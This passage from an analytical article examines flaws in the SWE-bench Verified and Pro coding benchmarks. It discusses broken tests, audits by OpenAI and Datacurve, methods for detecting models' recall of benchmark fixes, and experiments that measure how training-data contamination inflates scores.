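One review used AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The agents could search the repository, run the tests and study how models had failed. This helped them distinguish task descriptions that lacked necessary information from those whose gaps a programmer could fill by reading the nearby code. The agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher then made the final decision. The review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public split.

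In the other review, five experienced engineers looked at each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the gold patch before consulting the automated analysis, and judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. From the two results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

It sorted the flaws into four categories:

- Overly strict tests reject correct fixes over an unstated detail, as in the Pylint task.
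- Underspecified tasks have tests for behaviour that the description omits and that a solver could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests don't check enough of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes can pass, as in the NodeBB task.
- Misleading descriptions point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, in which the description asks for a single space but the hidden test expects two.

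The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers chose these as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Even the higher figure may be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the automated filter had passed.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and named no replacement. It traced many of the flaws to the use of existing commits, whose tests check one particular change and may reject other ways of doing the same thing. It called on experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

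OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. When the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another benchmark in its coding index in June, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. But the LessWrong post had reported the same kinds of flaws more than four months before OpenAI did.

### Why a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

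The best score on Pro's public split had reached 80.3% by the time of the audit. Even if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model could score above 70% without cheating or contamination, because it can still pass some of the broken tasks. Overly strict tests, underspecified tasks and misleading descriptions mostly cause good patches to fail, but low-coverage tests let incomplete patches pass.

OpenAI's figures make it possible to separate the two effects:

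| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Score of a solver that fails all of them and solves the rest | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Tasks broken mainly by low-coverage tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Score if the solver passes those as well | 76.7% | 75.4% |

Counting tasks with low-coverage tests as solvable raises the ceiling to about 75–77%, still below 80.3%. A model that scored 80.3% solved 587 tasks. Even if those included every sound task and every low-coverage one, the model must also have solved at least 26 of the other 170 broken tasks (15%) by the agents' count, or 36 of the other 180 (20%) by the engineers' count.

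The model could have solved these tasks by guessing well, remembering the fix, or finding the answer during the evaluation, since Pro's environments contained each repository's full history. The excess over the ceiling is therefore at most weak evidence of contamination. The gap between 70% and 80.3% also includes many passes that any model could have got from weak tests, so an evaluator should not attribute all of it to contamination.

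The mix of flaws also makes the score hard to interpret. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks properly, but unfair tests reject a sixth of those solutions, which lowers its score to 50%. If weak tests accept incomplete fixes for another 10% of the tasks, its score is 60% again. The score then matches the share of tasks the model solved properly, even though one in six of its passes is an incomplete fix.

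### Datacurve's check of individual verdicts

OpenAI counted broken tasks but did not measure how often the tests wrongly pass or fail a patch. The startup Datacurve tried to measure this in May 2026, when it released a rival benchmark called DeepSWE. It picked 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten combinations of model and settings three times on every task. An AI judge then decided whether each patch solved the problem.

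VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests. In one wrongly rejected case, the gold patch reorganized a helper function, while an agent put the same logic directly where the program needed it. The agent's patch worked, but the tests tried to import a name that existed only in the gold patch.

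The report also says that about a third of all verdicts on Pro were wrong. That fits the other two figures only if 8.5% and 24% are shares of all runs, which add up to 32.5%. If they were instead the shares of wrong patches accepted and correct patches rejected, respectively, the overall error rate would lie between them. If they are shares of all runs, the tests gave the models a score 15.5 points lower than the AI judge would have.

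Datacurve's figures are close to those of OpenAI's engineers, who found low-coverage tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and other flaws in 24.7%. The match may be partly luck, since Datacurve counted runs and OpenAI counted tasks. A task with a strict test produces a wrong verdict only in runs where the model submits a correct patch.

Datacurve's estimates are also imprecise. It examined about 900 runs on Pro, but they covered only 30 tasks, and a flawed test is likely to misjudge many patches for the same task. If each task's runs were either all misjudged or all judged correctly, the margin of error on the 24% would be about ±15 points. The AI judge can also make mistakes, and Datacurve has a commercial reason to show that its benchmark is better than Pro. Still, both audits suggest that Pro's tests reject correct patches more often than they accept wrong ones.

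Remembering the fix helps a model most on tasks whose tests reject correct patches. OpenAI's engineers found flaws of this kind in about a quarter of Pro's public tasks, compared with at least 15% of the tasks in Verified. Models seem to remember fewer of the fixes in Pro, but each one they do remember may add more to their scores.

### Replies from the benchmarks' creators

Press (2026), who co-created SWE-bench, rejected the idea that the benchmark is invalid because its data are public and models have trained on the answers. He pointed out in a post on X that scores were close to 0% at first, although the fixes were already on the web. This is a good argument that models don't automatically memorize whatever is public, but it is weaker for recent models, which are much larger and can recall more of their training data. GPT-5.2's reasoning on django-14725 is direct evidence that at least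 one of them used knowledge recalled from training.

Press had also replied on Hacker News to OpenAI's criticism of Verified. He said that the benchmark was now saturated at 93.9%, that models with lower scores still had room to improve, and that every benchmark becomes saturated eventually. His team had already released newer ones, including CodeClash, in which models compete against each other. OpenAI had said that tests rejected correct fixes and that models had memorized the answers. Press's reply addressed neither point, and other commenters objected that OpenAI's complaint was not about saturation.

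As a compromise, one commenter suggested that a model scoring 90% is surely better than one scoring 40%, but that nobody can tell whether a model scoring 93% is better than one scoring 90%, because the difference might come from recall. This fits OpenAI's audit. Flawed tasks make up about 16% of Verified, which is too few to explain a 50-point gap but more than enough to explain a 3-point gap.

In June 2026, the SWE-bench website still described Verified as a subset "for reliable evaluation" in which reviewers had made sure the tests were correct.

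Scale AI does not appear to have published a reply to OpenAI's audit. In October 2026, its web page for SWE-bench Pro did not mention the audit and still said that people had checked that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results. A test can meet both standards and still be unfair. The Flipt test, for instance, concerns the right operator and gives the same result every time, but rejects correct code.

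## Tests of what models remember

Outsiders cannot search the training data of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for the tasks in Verified and Pro, so they can instead show a model a small part of a task and ask about the rest. If the model supplies details that it couldn't have worked out from the prompt, those details were probably in its training data.

### OpenAI's automated questioner

After GPT-5.2 showed knowledge of `edit_only`, OpenAI tested how common such knowledge was. For every task in Verified, it used GPT-5 to question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and GPT-5 tried to get each model to produce details from this material.

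GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could adapt its questions to earlier answers. It could also write the first words of the other model's reply, such as "Let me be precise about the wording." After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and graded the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had the answer and could have revealed it, so a second judge checked each strong case for leaks. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

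The most convincing example is the fix to Django's username rule, which replaces `$` with `\Z`. GPT-5 prompted Gemini for the description and the patch, providing only the identifier, django-11099. Gemini produced a close paraphrase of the original description, the right file, and both changed lines with their line numbers. These details can't be inferred from the identifier, so the fix was almost certainly in Gemini's training data. The training data need not have included the benchmark itself, since 11099 is also the number of the pull request on GitHub.

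The other two examples are weaker. In one, GPT-5's hint to GPT-5.2 was that a certain Django function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". GPT-5.2 named the file and the login function, and wrote a two-line check that exits the function early if the username or password is missing. Someone who knew Django well could guess most of this from the hint. OpenAI calls the result the exact gold patch, and the two lines do match, but GPT-5.2 put them before the code that looks for the username under another label, such as `email`. This would break logins that use another label, so the patch might well have failed the pass-to-pass tests.

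Claude Opus 4.5 recited a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they appear in every copy of Astropy from shortly before the fix, including the one the harness gives the model. Reciting them is evidence that Opus had trained on Astropy's code, but not that it had seen the fix.

OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It did not publish how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence for any model. It also reported no comparison with tasks too new for the models to have seen, which would have shown how often a good guess is mistaken for recall. With 15 turns per task, even rare good guesses could affect many tasks. If each turn had a 1% chance of producing a guess good enough to convince both judges, about 14% of tasks, or 70 of the 500, would produce at least one.

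The examples also don't show which model is the most contaminated. OpenAI excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It also acknowledged that the three models it chose probably differ in ability.

*DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that verify chip designs, does report a rate for a much simpler test. It hid two passages in the specifications of each of 60 tasks and asked four models to fill them in. Each model exactly recovered between 0% and 5% of the 120 passages.

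### Fewer signs of recall on Pro

OpenAI ran the same procedure on Pro and found signs of contamination that were "significantly rarer and less egregious". No model produced a complete gold patch. Olivia Watkins, a researcher at OpenAI, said in Latent Space's podcast interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* that a couple of models might be very lightly familiar with one or two of the source repositories.

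Models had probably seen less of Pro than of Verified, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Pro's gold patches are much longer, which makes them harder to recite in full than a two-character change to Django. Scale's task descriptions also date from 2025, so a model with older training data couldn't recite them.

The result also applies only to models available in February 2026. OpenAI reported no new recall test when it withdrew its recommendation in July, although scores on Pro were much higher by then. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the benchmark, acknowledges that the public fixes predate the models it evaluates and that its precautions do not prevent memorization during training.

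### Revealing an issue piece by piece

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* reports the kind of overall figures that OpenAI left out. In its recall test, human experts showed the model fragments of each issue in Verified, from general to specific. After each answer, they checked for correct details that were not yet in the prompt, then either revealed more of the issue or stopped and asked the model for more concrete evidence.

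Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the 500 tasks, and every model recalled lines of the patch or details of the tests on more than 18%.

The 65% figure includes tasks on which the model recalled only which file or function the fix changed, and a model can often infer that. For example, Django keeps its username rules in `validators.py`, and a programmer who knows the project would look there first if a bug report said that Django accepts bad usernames. The 18% figure is harder to explain by inference, though a model could guess some very short patches.

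The paper does not report how often the experts would have credited a model with recall on a task it had never seen. This could have been tested with the 110 tasks from March 2026 that the paper uses to check its separate experiment with altered repositories. Without that test, 18% is the better guide to how many fixes the models could recall, and 65% should count as an estimate of how many tasks looked familiar.

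### Naming the faulty file

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025), an earlier study, did use comparison tasks. It gave ten models the name of a repository and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models couldn't see the code or a list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on Verified, at 76%.

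In a second test, Liang and colleagues gave models the faulty file with the relevant functions cut out and asked them to write the missing functions. They then measured how many five-token sequences in the answer also appeared in the corrected original. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Tasks | Correct file named, range across models | Highest overlap with the original function |
|---|---|---|
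| Verified | 60–76% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues from the same repositories | 50–68% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | below 53% | 13.9% |

In 27% of the Verified tasks, the issue text reveals the file the model has to identify by mentioning its path or importing code from it. But the order of the results stayed the same when Liang and colleagues left those tasks out.

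"The SWE-Bench Illusion" attributes the drop in models' accuracy at naming the file to fix, from Verified to newer issues, to memory of particular tasks. It attributes the further drop on other projects to familiarity with the 12 repositories. Both drops could have other causes. OpenAI's reviewers had removed tasks with unclear descriptions from Verified, which should make the right file easier to identify there, and the seven other projects may be organized in ways that make files harder to guess. The models still named the right file for at least half of the newer issues, so much of their success on Verified probably doesn't depend on having seen the specific task.

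The function test is better evidence of specific exposure, because on newer issues from the same repositories, the overlap fell almost to the level of the other projects.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan repeated the file-naming test with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025). They compared SWE-bench Verified with five Python projects from the BeetleBox bug collection and with recent tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new issues. From the issue text alone, Claude 3.5 named every file in the fix for 65% of Verified tasks but only 12% of BeetleBox tasks.

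That gap is misleadingly large, because naming every file is harder when a fix changes several. When naming one correct file is enough, Claude 3.5 scores 73% on Verified, up 8 points, and 43% on BeetleBox, up 31. The larger rise on BeetleBox suggests that its fixes typically involve more files.

Prathifkumar and colleagues also ran the test with a list of the repository's files. Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file this often:

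| Tasks | Issue text only | Issue text and file list |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34.0% | 74.0% |

With the list, Claude 3.5 did about as well on the January 2025 issues, which are newer than its training data, as on Verified. A gap of almost 40 points had disappeared, though the SWE-rebench samples are small (109 and 50 tasks). A system that takes the real benchmark can list and search the files, so remembering a path saves it some work but may not help it solve many more tasks.

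### Solving the same task in separate sessions

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) tests for recall by comparing a model's repeated solutions to the same task. The method assumes that a model will write a fix the same way every time if it remembers it, but will vary if it works the fix out. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine tasks from Verified five times each, always in a new session so that the model could not see its earlier attempts.

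The nine tasks were the three from OpenAI's published examples, three with suspected test flaws and three that nobody had reported as contaminated. Song calculated a contamination score for each task from how closely the patches matched the gold patch, how little that match varied and how much the patches resembled each other. A task counted as contaminated if it scored at least 0.6 out of 1.

Three tasks passed that mark:

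- On the two Django tasks from OpenAI's examples, Opus 4.6 wrote five identical patches each time. It took about five seconds per attempt and gave no analysis. The patches passed the tests even though the model had seen only the issue text.
- On astropy-7606, it wrote five almost identical patches that did not resemble the gold patch and would not fit the files. Song suggests that the model had memorized a different solution, possibly from an online discussion.

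The two Django patches are good evidence that the model knew the files, since a patch has to quote the lines around the change. Sameness alone is weaker evidence, because it can also mean that a task is easy. Both Django fixes are tiny, and each has an obvious solution. For the comparison group, Song chose tasks that fewer than half of the systems on public leaderboards had solved, and Opus 4.6 failed every attempt at them. The method may therefore have separated easy tasks from hard ones. Testing it on easy tasks created after the model's training would help settle this.

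Song sorted the tasks into contaminated and uncontaminated groups by their contamination scores, so the perfect separation Song reports between the two groups' scores, with a p-value of about 0.012, was guaranteed. Song acknowledges that nine tasks and one model are too few to generalize from.

The third task from OpenAI's examples, astropy-13236, scored only 0.509. Opus 4.6 analysed the problem and wrote five different patches, so Song calls the earlier report of contamination a false positive. But the two findings are compatible, because OpenAI had tested Opus 4.5, which recited the old code that the fix removes, and a model can know that code without knowing how the maintainers changed it.

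### False positives and false negatives

Liang and colleagues also tested recall more directly by showing a model the code just before the faulty lines and having it continue from there. They counted a task as memorized if the model reproduced at least one changed section exactly. o3-mini did so on 11.7% of Verified's tasks and Claude 4 Opus on 31.6%.

But a section can be a single line, which a good model may predict without having memorized it. The rate rose from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus, and better prediction could explain some of that increase.

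*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this kind of test goes wrong, using maths problems and seven models with public weights. Each model had to continue a problem from its first part. On MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark, the result depended heavily on how much text was left. With 60% of the problem shown, Qwen2.5-7B came close to the original wording on 31.5% of problems with eight or fewer words remaining, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25.

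Anand also used problems from a 2026 competition held after all seven models were released. When shown 80% of a problem's text, the models still completed 6.2% of the problems exactly, often because the problem ended in a stock request such as "Find m+n". When shown 60% or less, they completed none exactly.

Checking whether unrelated models can complete the same text can help remove such false positives. When Anand discounted problems that those models could also largely complete, the share that looked memorized fell from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3. This correction would be less suitable for Verified because most models have probably trained on Django, so it would also discard fixes that they have all memorized.

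Recall tests can also miss exposure, because a model may refuse to recite code or the questioner may never find the right prompt. OpenAI makes a refusal less likely by writing the start of the model's reply, but this cannot rule it out.

Later training can also remove a model's ability to recite text. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each. DeepSeek trained that model further to make one of its own, and Anand found that the resulting model could complete only 2.6%. The new model may have kept some of the benefit of exposure to the problems while losing their exact wording, although Anand did not test this. Companies also train their commercial models extensively after the initial stage, so a failure to recite Pro's patches is only weak evidence that a model never saw them.

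### From exposure to inflation

A perfect recall test would measure *c*, the exposed share of a benchmark. Inflation also depends on *q* − *u*, the gain from exposure, which a model's answers about a task don't reveal.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* reports that GPT-5.1 showed recall on more than 65% of Verified's tasks but solved only 44.6% of all the tasks when it attempted the benchmark normally. So on at least 20% of the tasks, or about 100, it recalled something and still failed. It might also have solved many of the other tasks without any recall.

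Even the stronger evidence is consistent with a wide range of score inflation. Suppose that exposure helps only on the 18% of tasks for which a model can recall lines of the patch or details of the tests. The inflation is about 8 points if exposure raises the model's success rate on those tasks by 45 points, as in the earlier worked example, but less than 2 points if it raises the rate by only 10.

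*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) also distinguishes whether a model has seen a task from how much that changes its score. In a controlled experiment, models trained on the answers to newly written coding tasks scored only 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on those tasks than models that had not seen the answers, even though the training data contained each answer 64 times.

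## Experiments that change the tasks or the training data

Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to try to measure how much exposure to a benchmark's tasks raises a model's score. In one, they disguise a task while keeping its bug and tests, and see whether the model does worse. In the other, they train a model on the benchmark's tasks and compare it with an otherwise identical model that hasn't seen them.

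### Disguising a repository

The study that tested models' recall by revealing issues piece by piece, *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, also disguised the tasks in Verified. It made four changes:

1. **Rewording the issue.** One language model rewrites the issue text, and another checks that no requirement has gone missing.
2. **Renaming.** The project's own files, functions and classes get new names. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`, with "Ledger" replacing "Query" in other names too. Names that belong to Python or to outside libraries stay the same.
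3. **Reordering definitions.** The functions and classes in a file appear in a random order, except where one has to come before another for the file to load.
4. **Rewriting code.** An AI agent rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

To reduce computation, the researchers reordered and rewrote only code that the gold patch affects. They made three disguised versions of each task and averaged the results.

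They also had to make sure that the bug was still there after they reordered or rewrote code, so they ran the project's tests and kept the new version only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. These tests could miss a change in untested behaviour, but such a change would seldom affect the score because the same tests are used for grading.

Renaming didn't require this check because the repository keeps its original names. A translation program substitutes the new names in everything the model reads and restores the original ones in the model's commands. Human reviewers also inspected 100 examples of each kind of change.

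All the models used the same simple harness. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to or took from the score:

| Model | Original score | Reworded issue | New names | New order | Rewritten code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 0.0 | −6.4 | −3.4 | −2.2 | −11.2 (to 35.6%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 0.0 | −7.4 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −8.4 (to 36.2%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | −2.0 | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.8 | −6.0 (to 66.8%) |
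| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | −14.4 (to 42.3%) |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, while rewording the issue barely lowered them. For DeepSeek, renaming alone lowered the score as much as all four changes together. The smaller effects of reordering and rewriting are harder to interpret because most of the repository kept its original form.

Gemini's fall is not comparable with the others because the researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall, where a disguise should matter most. If the disguise had made no difference on the other 200 tasks, Gemini's score on the full benchmark would have fallen by 8.6 points, about as much as GPT-5.1's.

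### A control with newer tasks

To check whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, the researchers tried it on 110 tasks that GPT-5.4-mini could not have seen in training, because they were created after its release. The model scored 17.27% with and without the disguise, so the researchers concluded that the disguise does not make the tasks harder to solve.

But a score of 17.27% on 110 tasks means only 19 were solved. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the margin of error on the difference is about ±7 points. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional drop on the newer tasks would lower its score by only about 4 points, well within the margin. The control therefore can't rule out that the disguise lowers scores by the same proportion on tasks the model has never seen. The researchers also ran the control with only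 one model.

The amount of work the model did is more informative. On Verified, the disguise raised GPT-5.4-mini's average number of actions by 76%, from 11.3 to 19.8. On the newer tasks, the average rose by only 8%, from 15.8 to 17.1. If the new names were equally confusing in any project, the average should have risen much more on the newer tasks. The model probably had a shortcut on Verified that the disguise took away.

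### Memory of fixes, familiarity or helpful names

That shortcut may not be a memory of the fix. Renaming could stop a model from recognizing a task whose solution it has seen. It could also make the model's general knowledge of a project less useful, such as where Django keeps its database code. And it could replace a helpful name with a confusing one, which would slow down even a programmer new to the project. `QuerySet` is a sensible name for a set of results from a database query, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting software. Only the first of these effects corresponds to inflation.

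One Django task shows how the disguise can slow an agent down. Django generates methods with names like `get_FOO_display`, and the bug is that these overwrite any method of the same name that a programmer has written. In the original repository, the agent searched for that name pattern, quickly found the line responsible and added a check for an existing method. In the disguised version, it explored the folders and searched the source and test files before it found the same code under the name `render_%s_label`, then looked through tests and settings to confirm the location. It took 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch. The original names helped the agent find the code, but it didn't need them to work out the fix.

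This seems typical. The two models with published breakdowns used more than 80% of their extra actions to explore the repository, and less than 20% to edit and test. The harness also stopped each run after 250 actions. DeepSeek's runs more than doubled in length, to an average of about 100 actions, so it may have failed some tasks because it reached the limit.

The disguise can also make unfair tests harder to pass. The hidden test for the Pylint task still requires a function called `get_annotation`. A model that sees only substitute names is less likely to guess that name by imitating the project's style.

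The researchers also used the disguise with 144 questions about how three other repositories work. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, again mainly because of the new names, while DeepSeek's fell by only half a point. Answering these questions doesn't involve recalling a bug fix, so renaming can lower a model's score for other reasons.

New issues from Django and the other SWE-bench repositories would make a better control, because models would know the code but not the fixes. If the disguise lowered scores just as much on those issues, the cause would have to be familiarity with the code or helpful names. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), the best system solved 22.96% of newer tasks from SWE-bench's repositories and 18.89% of those from other repositories, even though the other repositories contained less code. This suggests that familiarity matters, but the evidence is weak because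 the projects also differ in other ways.

Trying several kinds of new names would also help. *When Names Disappear* (2025), which studies how well models predict what short programs do, uses neutral labels such as `var1`, strings that are hard to tell apart, medical terms, and misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. All of these hide the original names, so if misleading names lowered scores on Verified far more than neutral ones, much of the drop would come from confusion rather than from the model being less able to rely on memory.

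### Other ways of altering the code

Scores can fall sharply even when researchers aren't trying to measure memorisation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMirage*, deliberately made Verified's repositories harder to navigate without changing their behaviour. They routed each import through a chain of four extra files, hid the file that needed fixing among near-copies, and moved constants into separate data files. The average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from about 5 to 13.

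This 17-point fall is larger than any in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, but Li and colleagues interpret it as a weakness in reasoning across files. A programmer with no memory of the project would also have found the altered versions harder. Any experiment that alters repositories therefore has to show that its changes would not also make an unfamiliar task harder.

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, used a simpler setting with less searching. They gave seven models a faulty Java function and a failing test, then repeated the experiment after renaming the function's variables, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and making other changes that people had rated as natural.

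On Defects4J, an old and widely used collection of bugs, every model did worse on the rewritten functions, by between 4 points (GPT-4o) and 16 points (Llama 3.1). On bugs from 2023, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o did about equally well on both versions, and GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 9 points. But these models could solve only 15 to 37 of the newer bugs, so none of those changes was statistically significant. According to the dates in the paper, the newer bugs also come from the last months covered by the models' training data, so the models may have seen some of them.

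The method also exaggerates the drops on the old bugs. De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in ten attempts at the original version. Some of those successes were lucky, so the average would probably have dropped on a second set of attempts even without any rewriting. This matters most for weak models such as StarCoder2, which fell from 14% to 6% on just 36 bugs.

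Still, the differences between bugs give better evidence of memory. For the four models with public weights, De Koning and colleagues measured how well each model could predict the original code, which is a sign of familiarity. Rewriting the code hurt performance most on the most predictable fifth of the bugs. For three of the four models, the drop grew again on the least predictable code, which suggests that these models also handle changes to unfamiliar code poorly.

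Renaming alone rarely hurt these models, apart from Gemma 2. The results may differ from those on Verified because De Koning and colleagues gave the models the faulty function instead of making them find it. This supports the idea that renaming hurts a model on Verified largely by making the right code harder to find.

### Rewriting the issue

Several studies have changed the issue text but not the repository, usually to make the tasks more like real requests. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, point out that people often send coding agents short, casual messages such as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." They rewrote 381 tasks from Verified and Pro in this style, often leaving out information, and tested seven models.

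Scores fell by 6.4 points on average, and the ranking changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, moved from fourth to second place. Further tests with four of the models suggest that the missing information caused these changes, rather than memorized issue texts.

When Kim and colleagues changed the style of the task descriptions but kept all the information, scores on bug fixes didn't change on average, and scores on new features fell by a statistically insignificant 1.8 points. When they removed the description of how the software should behave, scores on bug fixes fell by 8 points. Removing the instructions for reproducing the bug and the details of the user's system made little difference.

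The 8-point fall is also evidence against these models remembering many of the fixes, because a model that remembered a fix would depend less on a description of the correct behaviour.

An earlier study, *Saving SWE-Bench*, also turned issues into messages that a user might write. Kim and colleagues note that it changed several features of the text at once, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the score. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) proposes splitting each Pro issue into three successive requests. The procedure must preserve every requirement and technical detail, and it works for 700 of the 731 public tasks.

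Rewording has almost no effect in both *RealSWE* and *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, but models could still remember the tasks. A reworded issue still describes the same fault, and Kim and colleagues kept its code, error messages and file paths. A model that had seen the fix could recognize the task from these details. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment with maths questions, most of the gain from training on a question carried over to paraphrases of it.

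### Training on test tasks

Deliberate contamination avoids many of these problems, because the researcher knows which tasks the model has seen. The difference in accuracy on those tasks between the contaminated model and the clean one directly measures *q* − *u*.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) used this approach and found that a model can lose the benefit of exposure as it continues to train on other text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and put the answers to questions from seven benchmarks in a model's training data. The benefit grew with the number of copies and faded with further training, but with 144 copies it was still statistically significant after the model had trained on a great deal of other text.

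AI companies usually train a model further after this initial stage, called pre-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) tested how this further training changes the effects of contamination. They took four small models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and continued each model's pre-training on 25 billion tokens, with and without five copies of two sets of test tasks near the start. The sets were MBPP, the collection of short Python exercises, and GSM8K, a set of school maths questions.

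The contaminated models' scores jumped when they were trained on the test tasks, especially on the Python exercises. By the end of pre-training, their advantage over the uncontaminated models had almost disappeared. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained the models further on separate, uncontaminated exercises of the same kind, and the contaminated models again scored higher, mostly by 2 to 4 points. Effects this small are uncertain because the reported margins of error leave out chance differences between training runs. But the result suggests that a developer could find no inflation after pre-training and still release a model with an inflated score.

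The effect of contamination also depended on the type of further training. When the models learned from worked examples, the contaminated ones gained an advantage only on the benchmarks they had seen. With reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good answers, they also gained a smaller advantage on similar benchmarks they had not seen, so some of the improvement was genuine. The advantage specific to the exposed maths questions grew with model size after training on worked examples but shrank with size after reinforcement learning.

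Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on copies of the MATH benchmark, and their results suggest that some memorization is much less flexible. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, even models that had seen 316 copies did no better than uncontaminated ones. Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect of exposure, especially in larger models. All the models were tiny and could solve hardly any of the problems without having seen them, so they were probably relying entirely on rote recall.

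### Gains on tasks the model has not seen

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how far the gain spills over to unexposed tasks. They trained the open model Olmo 3 on half of the MBPP exercises they used and tested it on both halves. In a separate run, they replaced the exercises with differently worded versions that required essentially the same solution. HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, served as a comparison. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

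| Training material | Half used for training | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| Equivalent exercises | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

When half the tasks were exposed, exact copies raised the overall score by 9.5 points and equivalent exercises raised it by 8.0. But with equivalent exercises, the exposed and unexposed halves ended up only 1.5 points apart, so an evaluator who compared them would have missed almost all of the improvement.

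Not all of that improvement is inflation, however. Equivalent exercises also helped with HumanEval, which suggests the model had improved at short Python exercises in general. The scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. Olmo 3 had also seen equivalents of every MBPP exercise before the experiment, so its starting score may already have been inflated.

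Repositories could produce a similar effect. A model might learn from a fork that fixes the same bug in slightly different code, or from many earlier Django fixes that resemble the one in a task. Searching its training data for the gold patch would not reveal either source.

### How far the results carry over to repositories

Gains can be much larger when a model trains on test tasks intensively or just before the evaluation. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) added three copies of six maths and science benchmarks to a 7-billion-parameter model's final training. The model's average score was 10.8 points higher than after training on clean examples, with no gain on one maths contest and an 18-point gain on another. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), intensive training on test questions raised accuracy by 2 to 79 points, depending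 on the model and benchmark. These figures show how much deliberate cheating might achieve, but they are a poor guide to the effect of a few copies of a Django fix among trillions of words of training data.

The MBPP experiments also showed the model each problem together with its solution, whereas a recent copy of a repository contains the corrected code but usually not the issue it resolved. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang et al. (2025) trained models on only the solutions to programming tasks, which included translating code between languages and writing code from a description. These models' scores were not significantly different from those of uncontaminated models. This suggests that a copy of the fixed repository may help less than a web page showing the issue and the patch together. But when a task has a strict test, remembering even a function name can determine whether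 the model passes.

The length of Pro's gold patches should also limit the gain. When Schaeffer and colleagues made a heavily contaminated model's choice of words more random, it lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400. But a coding agent can recall one useful detail, work out the rest from the code and correct its mistakes by running tests, so it doesn't have to reproduce a patch in one go.

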